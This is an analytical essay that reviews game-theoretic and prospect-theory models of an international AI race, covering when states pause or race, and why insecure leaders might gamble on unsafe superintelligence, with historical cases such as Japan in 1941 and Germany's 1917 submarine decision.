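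Time could also weaken the pressure to race. Tan assumes that safety research improves the odds of keeping control at a diminishing rate. If two years of work give a 50% chance, four years give 75% and six years give 87.5%. A state that can verify that its rival is years away from deploying can spend that time on safety research. But a state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system at once if it verifies that its rival is almost ready. A leader who expected to lose power after a rival's victory would have the strongest reason to do this.

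### A cautious frontrunner and a reckless laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, a state can reduce the danger by pausing, even when its rival races. The model has two states, a frontrunner and a less capable laggard, and each chooses between racing and pausing to make its AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Pausing slows a state down but leaves it in the competition, unlike a permanent ban.

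C is how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where winning safely counts as 1. When the winner takes everything, losing safely counts as 0, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it. The states' choices also depend on the gap in their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds":

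- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The difference between pausing together and pausing alone is greatest when the states are equally capable. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if C is above about 1.6. But a state should pause while its rival races only if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, states that dread a catastrophe will still race if they expect their rival to.

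Subversion appears when one side has a clear lead. With a gap of 0.2, for example, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. It should pause whatever the laggard does if C is above about 1.35, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race against a paused frontrunner if C is below about 3.56, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C lies between these figures for both states, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes advantage of the pause by racing.

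The two states can have different values of C. A risk-acceptant or dominance-seeking leader has a low C, because catastrophe seems small to such a leader compared with the difference between victory and defeat. Suppose that the frontrunner's C is 5 and the laggard's is 2. Two leaders with a C of 5 would both pause, but this laggard races while the frontrunner still pauses. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, since the laggard has a 38% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 15% chance of losing control. If the frontrunner raced too, the chance would be 15%. A reckless leader does more harm in a close race than from far behind, because a rival with a C of 5 should respond by racing too when the two states are equally capable.

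In this model, a bold leader with a comfortable lead is surprisingly easy to restrain. With a gap of 0.2, the leader should match a laggard's pause even if it sees catastrophe as no worse than a safe defeat (C = 0). Racing would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but the 15% risk of catastrophe would outweigh that gain. This assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead and believes the laggard has really paused.

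Greater uncertainty about the technology also favors pausing. When the states are equally capable, doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the value at which a lone pause makes sense from about 8.9 to 2.2.

The weakest part of the model is its input. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In the largest of these, covering more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which does not establish a figure of 15%. Roussel and colleagues also infer from open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes that states increasingly fear a loss of control. That may be true of governments in general, but it is little evidence of a particular ruler's C, and in Subversion a single ruler with a low C is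 enough to spoil the pause.

### How one determined racer can be enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler game. Two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to finish receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

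If only one country accelerates, its expected reward rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is smaller than c, it is a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching its rival. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 20.

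| Outcome for one country | c = 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 30 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

In this model, unlike in Tan's, a greater shared danger deters a country from starting the race, because neither country bears c if both hold back. But it cannot deter a country whose rival has already accelerated. That country bears c whatever it does, so c cancels out of the comparison, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is worth 20 more than holding back in both columns.

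Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have the same payoffs and see the risks in the same way, and leave differences between them to future research. If one leader sees c as 10 and the other as 30, the first accelerates whatever the other does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint but accelerates in response, and ends up with 30 instead of 60. A leader who agreed that c was 30 but cared more about finishing first would have the same effect. If A were 500 for that leader, accelerating alone would raise the expected reward by 120, four times the cost. Unlike in Roussel and colleagues' model, the cautious country is no safer if it holds back alone, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the full cost.

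Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and cooperation is easier if cautious development earns more. Suppose c is 10 and a country earns 2 more per round by staying at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. If both countries must choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but not when the chance is 20%. For a leader who values finishing first at 500, restraint fails once the chance is above about 1.8%. Such a leader would start racing long before an ordinary one, so early acceleration could be a useful warning sign. However, a leader who simply expected AGI sooner would behave the same way.

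The danger in that game is a single loss when AGI arrives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar analysis to risks that build up along the way, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation again depends on the players caring about those risks.

### When holding back is the gamble

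Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each state's first choice is for both to hold back. They consider the risks of losing control of the AI and of a great-power war. They also argue that even a successful project could destroy democracy in the country that built it, since whoever controlled the AI would have overwhelming power at home. Given these risks, a state would build superintelligence only if it expected its rival to.

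That expectation can be enough to make a state build superintelligence. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese supremacy. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It is not risk-acceptant, because it is choosing the smaller chance of disaster.

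Their payoffs for one state, corrected to match their description, are as follows. (The printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the numbers are illustrative, and the trust required rises quickly as building alone becomes more attractive. If building alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to build. If it is worth more than 10, a state should build even if it is certain that its rival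 will hold back.

The last case is a dominance-seeking leader, which Katzke and Futerman exclude by assuming that states want to survive and be secure. They assume this because they are answering people who say that the United States must race to protect itself, and against that argument the assumption is fair. But they also think that proof of a rival's rationality could help to establish trust, and such proof would not reassure anyone who suspected that the rival rationally preferred supremacy to shared safety.

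A leader who likes risk but does not seek dominance may be more willing to hold back. In a trust dilemma, holding back is the riskier choice because it brings either the best result or the worst, while building guarantees something in between. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts of security. A risk-acceptant leader who valued them by their squares would hold back if there were just over a 1% chance that the rival would do the same. A risk-averse leader who valued them by their square roots would need a chance of about 36%. The boldest leader in a crisis could therefore be the most willing to trust an agreement, provided that they wanted security more than supremacy.

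## Prospect theory: why leaders facing losses take larger risks

The models so far give each leader a fixed attitude to risk. Psychologists have found that the same person can be cautious when things are going well and bold when facing a loss. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes this pattern mathematically. If it applies to heads of government, an ordinary leader could become risk-acceptant simply by falling behind.

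### How people weigh gains, losses and odds

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, whereas in expected utility theory they judge the situation they will end up in. The reference point is usually their present situation, but it can also be something they hoped for or thought they deserved.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and estimated its formulas from an experiment. A gain or loss of x has the value

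v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 represents loss aversion. A loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases, and people in the experiment accepted an even bet only if they could win about twice what they could lose. The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity: each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. The second hundred dollars won adds less pleasure than the first, which encourages caution about gains, while the second hundred lost adds less pain than the first, which encourages boldness about losses.

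People also treat probabilities unevenly. A loss with probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

In prospect theory, people weigh a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 11%, an even chance as if it were 45%, and a 95% chance as if it were 85%. These figures use an exponent of 0.69 in the theory's probability-weighting function. The exponent for gains is 0.61.

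Suppose someone must choose between losing 50 for certain and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The sure loss scores about −70. Losing 100 scores about −129, and weighting that by 45% gives about −59, so the person prefers the gamble even though the average loss is the same. If the possible loss is 1,000, the gamble scores about −446 and the person accepts the sure loss. The person prefers the gamble only if the possible loss is below about 123.

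A 5% chance of losing 1,000 also has an average loss of 50, but its value under prospect theory is about −109. Someone who would risk an even chance of losing 100 to avoid a sure loss of 50 will therefore accept that sure loss to avoid a 5% chance of losing 1,000.

Prospect theory therefore predicts that leaders who see themselves falling behind will gamble to prevent it, though there is a limit to the risks they will take, and that they will be wary of small chances of catastrophe. It makes no prediction about extremely small chances, such as Compton's three in a million. Tversky and Kahneman say that people may greatly overweight these or ignore them altogether, and that their formula fits best for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

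The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Twenty-two of them showed the whole pattern, avoiding risk when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and seeking it when a loss was likely or a gain unlikely. The choices gave no sign that students who took more risks with gains also took more risks with losses.

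### One choice, three thresholds

The highest risk of catastrophe a leader will accept depends on the leader's reference point. Suppose supremacy is 100 units better than holding back, which is 100 units better than catastrophe. A risk-neutral leader would accept up to a 50% risk of catastrophe. For the same outcomes, prospect theory's 1992 formulas give three different thresholds, depending on the reference point.

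| Reference point | What holding back looks like | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supremacy | A sure loss of 100 | 64% |
| The leader's position if they hold back | No change | 21% |
| Catastrophe | A sure gain of 100 | 29% |

The first row fits a dominance-seeking leader, who sees anything short of supremacy as a loss. It also fits a more ordinary leader who has come to believe the country is entitled to supremacy. The second row has the lowest threshold because the leader would risk a loss to make a gain, so loss aversion applies in full.

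These figures assume that catastrophe is not far worse than holding back. Suppose holding back means a loss of 50, catastrophe a loss of 1,000, and success a return to the reference point. A risk-neutral leader would accept up to a 5% risk of catastrophe, but a leader who follows the 1992 formulas would accept only about 2.5%. If success also brought a gain of 100, the risk-neutral leader would accept nearly 14% and the other about 5%. When success only restores the reference point, prospect theory makes a leader bolder than a risk-neutral one if catastrophe is less than about four times as bad as holding back, and more cautious if it is worse than that.

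Much therefore depends on how leaders compare losing control of AI with losing to a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on verifying AI agreements through the chips themselves, suggests that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, but it does not estimate how strong that preference is.

### Presidents and deterrence games

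Political scientists have applied prospect theory to foreign policy since the 1990s. *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy, 2003) surveys its implications for international relations, domestic politics and law. *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (McDermott, 1998) is one of the fullest tests of the theory. It examines two American presidents, each in good and bad circumstances, which partly rules out the explanation that some presidents are simply bolder than others.

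Jimmy Carter kept the deposed Shah of Iran out of the United States from January to October 1979, when McDermott judges that Carter's position was relatively good. He let the Shah in after his own position had worsened. In 1980, with Americans held hostage in Tehran, he ordered a rescue mission that had a high chance of failure, and it failed. Dwight Eisenhower was cautious during the Suez crisis of 1956, when McDermott places him in a position of gains. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, he faced losses and took the risk of lying publicly about the plane's purpose.

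McDermott judged each president's circumstances from sources such as memoirs, interviews and opinion polls. To avoid circular reasoning, she measured the riskiness of the options separately, by how widely their possible outcomes varied. O'Neill's objection that political outcomes have no natural scale applies to this measure. McDermott also chose the cases to demonstrate the theory, so they show that it can fit presidential decisions but not how often it does.

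*A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian 2002) reworks three standard deterrence games by replacing expected utility with prospect theory. The resulting conditions for success and causes of failure contradict the conventional understanding of deterrence. The table above shows how this can happen. Suppose a state can accept the status quo or challenge it, and a challenge will lead either to a concession or to a ruinous fight. If the state sees the status quo as a gain, it gives up the challenge once the chance of a fight exceeds 29%, but if it sees the status quo as a loss, the chance must exceed 64%. A threat that deters a satisfied state can therefore fail to deter a dissatisfied one.

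*Validation of Rational Deterrence Theory* (Taquechel, 2010), a master's thesis by a US Coast Guard officer, applied Berejikian's games to Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missile crisis. It treated Japan as facing losses in 1941 and both superpowers as enjoying gains in 1962. Deterrence failed in the first case and worked in the second, as prospect theory predicts, but Taquechel already knew both results when he classified the countries.

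### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known example of a government choosing terrible odds over a certain loss. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years without winning. Military spending had risen from 11% of the government's budget in 1936 to almost 40% in 1940, according to Kobayashi's *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦* ("The war with the United States from the viewpoint of prospect theory", 2025). The war effort relied on oil that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands controlled.

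President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The State Department saw the freeze as a justified warning. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* recounts that, with British and Dutch support, it amounted to an economic blockade.

The blockade gave Japan a deadline. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's Planning Board, warned that if nothing changed, the country would find itself "totally exhausted and unable to rise in the future". He expected Japan to collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that Japan had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a "sweeping victory" in that time. He advised abandoning the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

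The army disagreed. The Americans wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and Hideki Tojo, the war minister, told the cabinet on 14 October that withdrawal was the central issue. He became prime minister that month. Kobayashi quotes him reminding a conference with the Emperor on 5 November that Japan had sent a million men to China, suffered well over 100,000 casualties and spent tens of billions of yen. Tojo said all this had to produce results. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, again demanded withdrawal, and on 1 December Japan's leaders decided to go to war. The historian Eri Hotta argues that most of them understood they were almost certain to lose.

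Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the leaders' deliberations and found that the riskiness of the policies people recommended was linked to their reference point. The group had come to see its options as a choice between losses and chose war to avoid the loss that seemed certain. Kobayashi explains that the reference point in this analysis was the ambition of a Japanese-led bloc, the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, and that even a peaceful settlement was a defeat compared with that.

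This fits prospect theory's general pattern, but the calculations support it less well. If the leaders put the chance of defeat at 90%, then under the theory's 1992 formulas they would choose war only if defeat seemed no more than about a third worse than withdrawal. Yet in defeat Japan would lose not only its position in China, as it would by withdrawing, but also the lives and wealth consumed by the war.

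Kobayashi argues that withdrawal felt like an enormous loss to the army because it meant abandoning a decade of expansion and accepting a humiliating place in an order run by Britain and the United States. He cites research showing that people often commit more to a failing policy to justify what they have already spent. He also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, who reaches a similar explanation by combining prospect theory with realism, the school that explains foreign policy by the balance of power. Taliaferro argues that great powers persist with costly ventures in distant regions because they cannot accept a loss of power or prestige.

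Tojo's speech supports this reading. But if withdrawal felt almost as bad as defeat, expected utility theory can explain the choice nearly as well without loss aversion.

Kobayashi goes too far in calling the decision inevitable. By his own account, the army general staff planned in 1938 to wind down the war in China if it had not ended by 1940, and dropped the plan only when commanders in the field objected. Nagano faced the same oil deadline as the army but at first advised a settlement, so people facing the same loss may still disagree about whether to gamble.

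### Does a theory of individual bets explain governments?

The reference point is the theory's weakest part. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge having no formal theory of how people frame a choice before evaluating it. An analyst who knows that a leader gambled can usually find a loss the leader might have been trying to avoid. Levi and Whyte reduce this problem by using what the leaders said at the time. But officials who already wanted war may have talked about losses to persuade the others.

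Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the reference point. Berejikian and Zwald gave members of the public hypothetical deterrence crises and changed only the wording of the possible outcomes. The wording affected how much risk people would accept and how willing they were to escalate. Researchers have also tested politicians, who may respond differently from the public.

Another objection is that governments decide in groups, while the theory describes individuals. Kobayashi criticises Levi and Whyte for treating the conference as a single decision-maker when the army, navy and cabinet had different interests. He also notes that the transcripts come from July to December 1941, when negotiations were stalling. Pressure to agree could have produced the same decision without any loss aversion. He instead studies the army, which he considers the driving force and fairly united.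 Rothman (2011), in *Domestic Politics and Prospect Theory in International Conflict*, compared psychological and domestic political explanations of Japan's earlier decision to fight Russia in 1904 and found that the psychological ones had clear limits. The objection about groups is weaker for a dictator who decides almost alone.

Critics also doubt that small bets in a laboratory reveal much about war. Tversky and Kahneman point to an experiment at Beijing University in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff. This supports the claim that people overweight small probabilities, but because the students could only win money, it doesn't show how people behave when they could lose everything.

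The original 1979 findings have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* repeated the experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 patterns it tested appeared in the combined results, though usually in weaker form. The least reliable was the switch from caution with gains to risk-taking with losses, which matters most here. It appeared in 73% of the relevant comparisons across all countries. In the simplest case, a choice between a sure amount and an 80% chance of a third more, it appeared in every country. The one pattern that failed overall involved questions on which people were evenly divided about both gains and losses, so there was no majority preference to reverse. Many individuals also went against the majority, so even a reliable average is an uncertain predictor of how one ruler will choose.

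### A laggard and a frontrunner in AI

A state that is losing the AI race may see waiting as a sure loss, which gives it a reason to take risks both with its own project and in stopping its rival's. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. This willingness to take risks helps MAIM, because the state threatening sabotage is the one facing a loss, so it may accept a higher risk of war than its rival expects. A frontrunner that measures gains and losses from its present position should be more cautious and more willing to give up its project.

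But the frontrunner may measure gains and losses from a different reference point. Kahneman and Tversky, whom Berejikian and Zwald quote, describe the reference point as "the state to which one has become adapted", and add that it can be something only imagined. If a government has spent years expecting to win, giving up the project feels like losing something it already owns. Then both sides are trying to avoid a loss, and perhaps neither will back down.

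For the laggard, the reference point could decide whether it races at all. In the example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* where the frontrunner had a lead of 0.2 and paused, the laggard raced if its C, the cost of catastrophe, was below about 3.56. Take a laggard whose C is 2. If it counts from victory, the value formula reduces its C to about 1.6, because defeat already hurts so much that catastrophe adds less. It races. If it has come to accept second place and counts from there, loss aversion raises its C to about 4.1, and it pauses. (This leaves out the weighting of probabilities.)

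Pressure on the laggard can push it to take larger risks. The United States intended its economic measures against Japan in 1941 as a warning, but with its oil running out, Japan then faced a loss by a predictable date if it waited. Cutting off a rival's supply of advanced chips could have a similar effect, although less abruptly, because chips a country already has keep working, while oil gets used up. The frontrunner may also become less cautious if its lead starts to shrink, even while it is still ahead, because it would then be facing a loss too.

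## Gambling for survival: leaders who expect to lose power

A leader who expects to lose power may take enormous risks because only an unlikely success would let them keep it. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Prospect theory explains risk-taking by how people feel about losses, but a leader may gamble for resurrection even if they feel losses no more keenly than gains.

### Why the worst outcomes stop mattering

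Suppose a leader is losing a war. Settling now would mean removal from office, which is worth 0.1 to the leader on a scale where victory is worth 1 and death 0. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of victory, so it is worth 0.28 on average if defeat would mean only removal, and 0.20 if defeat would mean death. Both are better than the 0.1 from settling, so the leader fights on.

The country's interests differ from the leader's. If the country values settlement at −10, victory at 20 and defeat at −60, fighting on with a 20% chance of victory is worth −44. The country should settle unless the chance of victory is above 62.5%. For the leader, a 10% chance is enough to justify fighting on if defeat means death, and any chance is enough if defeat means removal.

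George Downs and David Rocke formalized this idea in 1994. In their model, voters know less than the leader about how a war is likely to go, so they judge the leader partly by the result. A leader who will be removed after a poor result suffers no more from a disastrous one. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), describe the leader's punishment as "truncated", because someone about to lose office has little time in power left to lose.

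### How the rules for keeping office create gamblers

Some of Downs and Rocke's leaders are more adventurous by temperament than others. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) shows that leaders with no taste for risk will also gamble, even when everyone has all the relevant information.

In their model, two countries dispute something that they can divide, and x is the share that a leader's country gets. The leader stays in office if more than half of the selectorate, the people whose support decides who rules, remains loyal. The leader cares only about staying in office, which counts as 1, while removal counts as 0. The value of any outcome to the leader is therefore the probability of keeping office after it, which is approximately

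u(x) = Φ[√n × (s(x) − 1/2)]

Here n is the size of the selectorate, s(x) is the probability that each member supports the leader after outcome x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability. The result is an S-shaped curve that is almost flat when the outcome is very bad or very good, and steep around the point where the leader is about to lose a majority.

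Suppose the selectorate has 200 people and s(x) = x. A leader heading for a share of 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. Now suppose a new military strategy offers a two-in-three chance of a share of 0.6 and a one-in-three chance of total defeat. The average share is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of keeping office rises to about 61%. If the same leader were already heading for 0.6, a 50-50 gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would reduce their chance of keeping office from 92% to 54%. These figures are approximate, and an exact calculation would show a larger contrast.

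Prospect theory predicts the same pattern, but here the turning point depends on how much support the leader needs, so it would exist even for a leader without loss aversion. Goemans and Fey use this to answer Fearon, who thought risk-acceptant leaders were rare. They argue that leaders who accept every kind of gamble may be rare, but leaders who accept risk only in bad circumstances do not seem to be.

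The model also shows when a stronger state will concede enough to stop a desperate opponent from gambling. Suppose the stronger state's leader needs half of what is in dispute to keep a majority. If the weaker state's leader needs 40%, some division keeps both in office, and they settle. If the weaker leader needs two-thirds, no such division exists. The stronger leader then prefers to let the other gamble, because a settlement that prevented it would leave the stronger leader with too little to keep a majority.

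Goemans and Fey simplify considerably. They assume that leaders can choose any gamble with the right average, and that removal after a total defeat is no worse for a leader than removal after a narrow one. The second assumption matters a great deal when the disaster might kill the leader.

### Germany's submarine decision

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders doubted that they could win the First World War on land. They also feared that a compromise peace that brought only higher taxes might end in revolution. The ruling elite had refused to share power with the working class, whose party was the largest in parliament, and hoped instead to repay the people for their sacrifices with conquered land and money from defeated enemies. Britain's leaders were preparing to reward their people by extending the vote, which they did in 1918.

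Germany had one gamble left, unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. It might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, they asked him where Germany would be by autumn if it had not used its submarines. On 8 January 1917 the army's commander, Paul von Hindenburg, wrote, "We count upon war with America". The government decided the next day to go ahead, and the United States entered the war in April.

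The British knew this gamble was likely. Even so, David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, demanded full reparation and the removal of Prussia's "military caste", terms his government knew Germany would reject. Goemans and Fey see this as the case in their model where the stronger side would rather face the gamble than make concessions to avoid it.

They also consider two other explanations. Germany might have wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already launched such campaigns twice and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. Or it might have feared that its enemies would break any peace agreement. In that case it would have wanted land that made Germany easier to defend. But it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, and most of its new demands were for economic gains.

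The case is good evidence that senior officials knowingly chose a gamble, but weaker evidence of why. The admirals' question to the chancellor fits prospect theory just as well, since they were comparing a risk with what they saw as a certain loss. Bethmann Hollweg also had a more immediate problem than revolution, since he might lose office if he refused to gamble. A member of parliament wrote in his diary that December that the chancellor's days in office were numbered "unless he yields".

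In the spring of 1918, Germany gambled again on a huge offensive in the west before most of the American army had arrived. The offensive failed, and revolution came that November. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, says that what the German and Russian leaders expected to happen to them after losing office can explain why they fought on once they knew they were losing, while the risk of losing office cannot by itself. His earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), argues that the rulers with most reason to fight on are those between democracy and full dictatorship. A democratic leader who loses a war can usually retire in peace, and a very repressive dictator can survive a modest defeat by crushing the opposition. A ruler in between may face exile, prison or death after a small defeat as well as a large one.

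### Do insecure leaders start more conflicts?

If gambling for resurrection is common, leaders who are about to lose office should start more conflicts than secure ones. The theory of diversionary war makes the same prediction for other reasons. It holds that a foreign crisis rallies the public around leaders or lets them blame their failures on an enemy.

Chiozza and Goemans tested the prediction on leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Their main analysis covers 1,364 leaders and 7,776 observations, each for one leader in one year. They first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from circumstances such as economic growth, the leader's age and how long leaders in that country usually lasted. They then tested whether leaders at higher risk started more international crises. They also estimated how crises affected the risk of losing office, since a crisis can increase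 that risk.

The prediction failed. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would start a crisis in a given year.

| Risk of losing office | Autocracy | Democracy | Regime in turmoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Median | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| High | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

In each kind of regime, secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. One explanation is that secure leaders can lose a crisis and still stay in power. Another is that foreign governments avoid giving a desperate leader an opportunity to fight. There was also no sign that the public rallied around its leaders, since a higher risk of crisis made leaders more likely to lose office.

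Victory did seem to help autocrats stay in office, as gambling for resurrection requires. An autocrat at peace had a 6.8% chance of losing office in a given year, compared with 2.9% after a victory. Defeat made no significant difference to this risk. However, Goemans notes that a later study he wrote with Chiozza found that victory did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office.

Other research is just as inconsistent. Meernik and Waterman found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force, but Morgan and Anderson found that British governments were more aggressive when support for the prime minister's party was low. Patrick James complained in 1987 that seldom had "so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice".

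Chiozza and Goemans's results are strong evidence against the idea that insecure leaders generally start international crises, but weaker evidence about leaders who are nearly certain to fall. An average across more than a thousand leaders can hide how those few behaved. Leaders may also have judged their risk of losing office differently from the study's estimates. The study counts new crises, whereas Germany was deciding how to continue a war it was already fighting. The statistical method also assumes that a leader's age affects crises only by changing the risk of losing office, although older leaders may be more cautious for other reasons.

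### What happens to leaders who fall

The results may also be mixed because researchers have treated all ways of losing office alike. Goemans separates regular removals, which follow a country's usual rules, from irregular ones, which involve force or the threat of it, typically in a coup. About 8% of leaders suffered exile, prison or death after a regular removal, compared with 80% after an irregular one. A new ruler has good reason to impose these punishments to prevent the old one from organising a comeback.

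He finds that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of regular removal, but significantly changes the risk of irregular removal. He therefore concludes that the logic of diversionary war applies only to leaders who fear being overthrown. The finding shows that these leaders have a motive to fight, but does not by itself show that they act on it.

Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, may have gone to war to stay in power. In 1978 he purged his inner circle, and army units loyal to his deputy rebelled. Survivors fled to Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them, which started a war. Goemans argues that a ruler can use a war to get rid of dangerous soldiers, who may die at the front. Amin could have gained from this even without winning, so his calculation differed from Germany's. An AI project would not remove a ruler's enemies in this way, at least not until the AI was powerful enough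 to help find them.

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the result of a dispute has little effect on their hold on power and when losing power would not bring severe punishment. This helps to explain why some kinds of dictatorship fight more than others.

### When failure would kill the leader too

In the usual version of the theory, a leader gambles freely because a disaster for the country is no worse for the leader than an ordinary failure. Losing control of a superintelligence could be different, since it might kill the leader along with everyone else. How much this matters depends on what the leader expects to happen to them after losing power.

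Suppose a leader values staying in power at 1, a safe retirement at 0.5, and exile, prison or death at 0. With Goemans's averages, a leader who expects a regular removal has an expected payoff of 0.46, and one who expects an irregular removal has an expected payoff of only 0.10. Suppose also that successfully building superintelligence would keep the leader in power. The accepted-risk thresholds are then as follows.

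| Expected removal | Failure only costs the leader office | Failure kills the leader | Failure also kills people the leader cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Any risk short of certainty | 54% | 27% |
| Irregular | Any risk short of certainty | 90% | 45% |

The first column assumes that removal is equally bad whether or not the leader gambles. The last column counts catastrophe as −1 instead of 0. The prospect of dying restrains a leader who can expect a safe retirement much more than one who expects a coup, because the second leader already faces something nearly as bad as death. Concern for a family or a country halves both thresholds, though even 45% is a very high risk for one person to take on behalf of everyone else.

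These figures probably exaggerate how desperate overthrown leaders are, because they treat exile as no better than death. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in 1918 and Amin fell in 1979, and each lived in exile for more than twenty years.

Timing also limits the gamble. A ruler who expects a coup next month cannot save themselves with an AI two years away. The danger is greater when a leader expects to fall in a few years and thinks superintelligence could arrive first, because they then have a reason to skip safety work that might take too long. Once the AI is nearly ready, even a ruler with weeks left might order its release.

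Superintelligence might also be a more attractive prize than victory in war. Leaders can win a war and still lose the next election, as Winston Churchill did in 1945 and George H. W. Bush did after the Gulf War. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have overwhelming power at home, a leader who gained control of one could defeat foreign rivals and domestic enemies together.

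A leader cannot build or release such a system alone, however. Help may be harder to get from engineers and officers who expect to live comfortably under the next government, since they have no reason to risk their lives for the current one. In 1917, by contrast, much of Germany's elite expected to fall with the monarchy, which made them more willing to support its gambles.

### Where losing power is dangerous today

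Leaders lose office more often in democracies than in autocracies. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, a democratic leader at peace had about a 17% chance of losing office each year, compared with about 7% for an autocrat. But a democratic leader usually leaves under established rules and can expect to be safe afterwards. There are exceptions, such as South Korea, which has imprisoned several former presidents, and a leader anywhere who expects prosecution has more reason to cling to power. Even so, prison after a fair trial, with a chance of a pardon, is much better than the execution some deposed autocrats face.

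A dictator's willingness to gamble to keep power depends heavily on whether he can retire safely. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and let him live on a pension. Soldiers shot Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, days after he lost power. A ruling party that can replace its leader without destroying its own authority can safely be lenient. When a regime depends on one person, anyone who overthrows that person has more to fear from leaving them alive.

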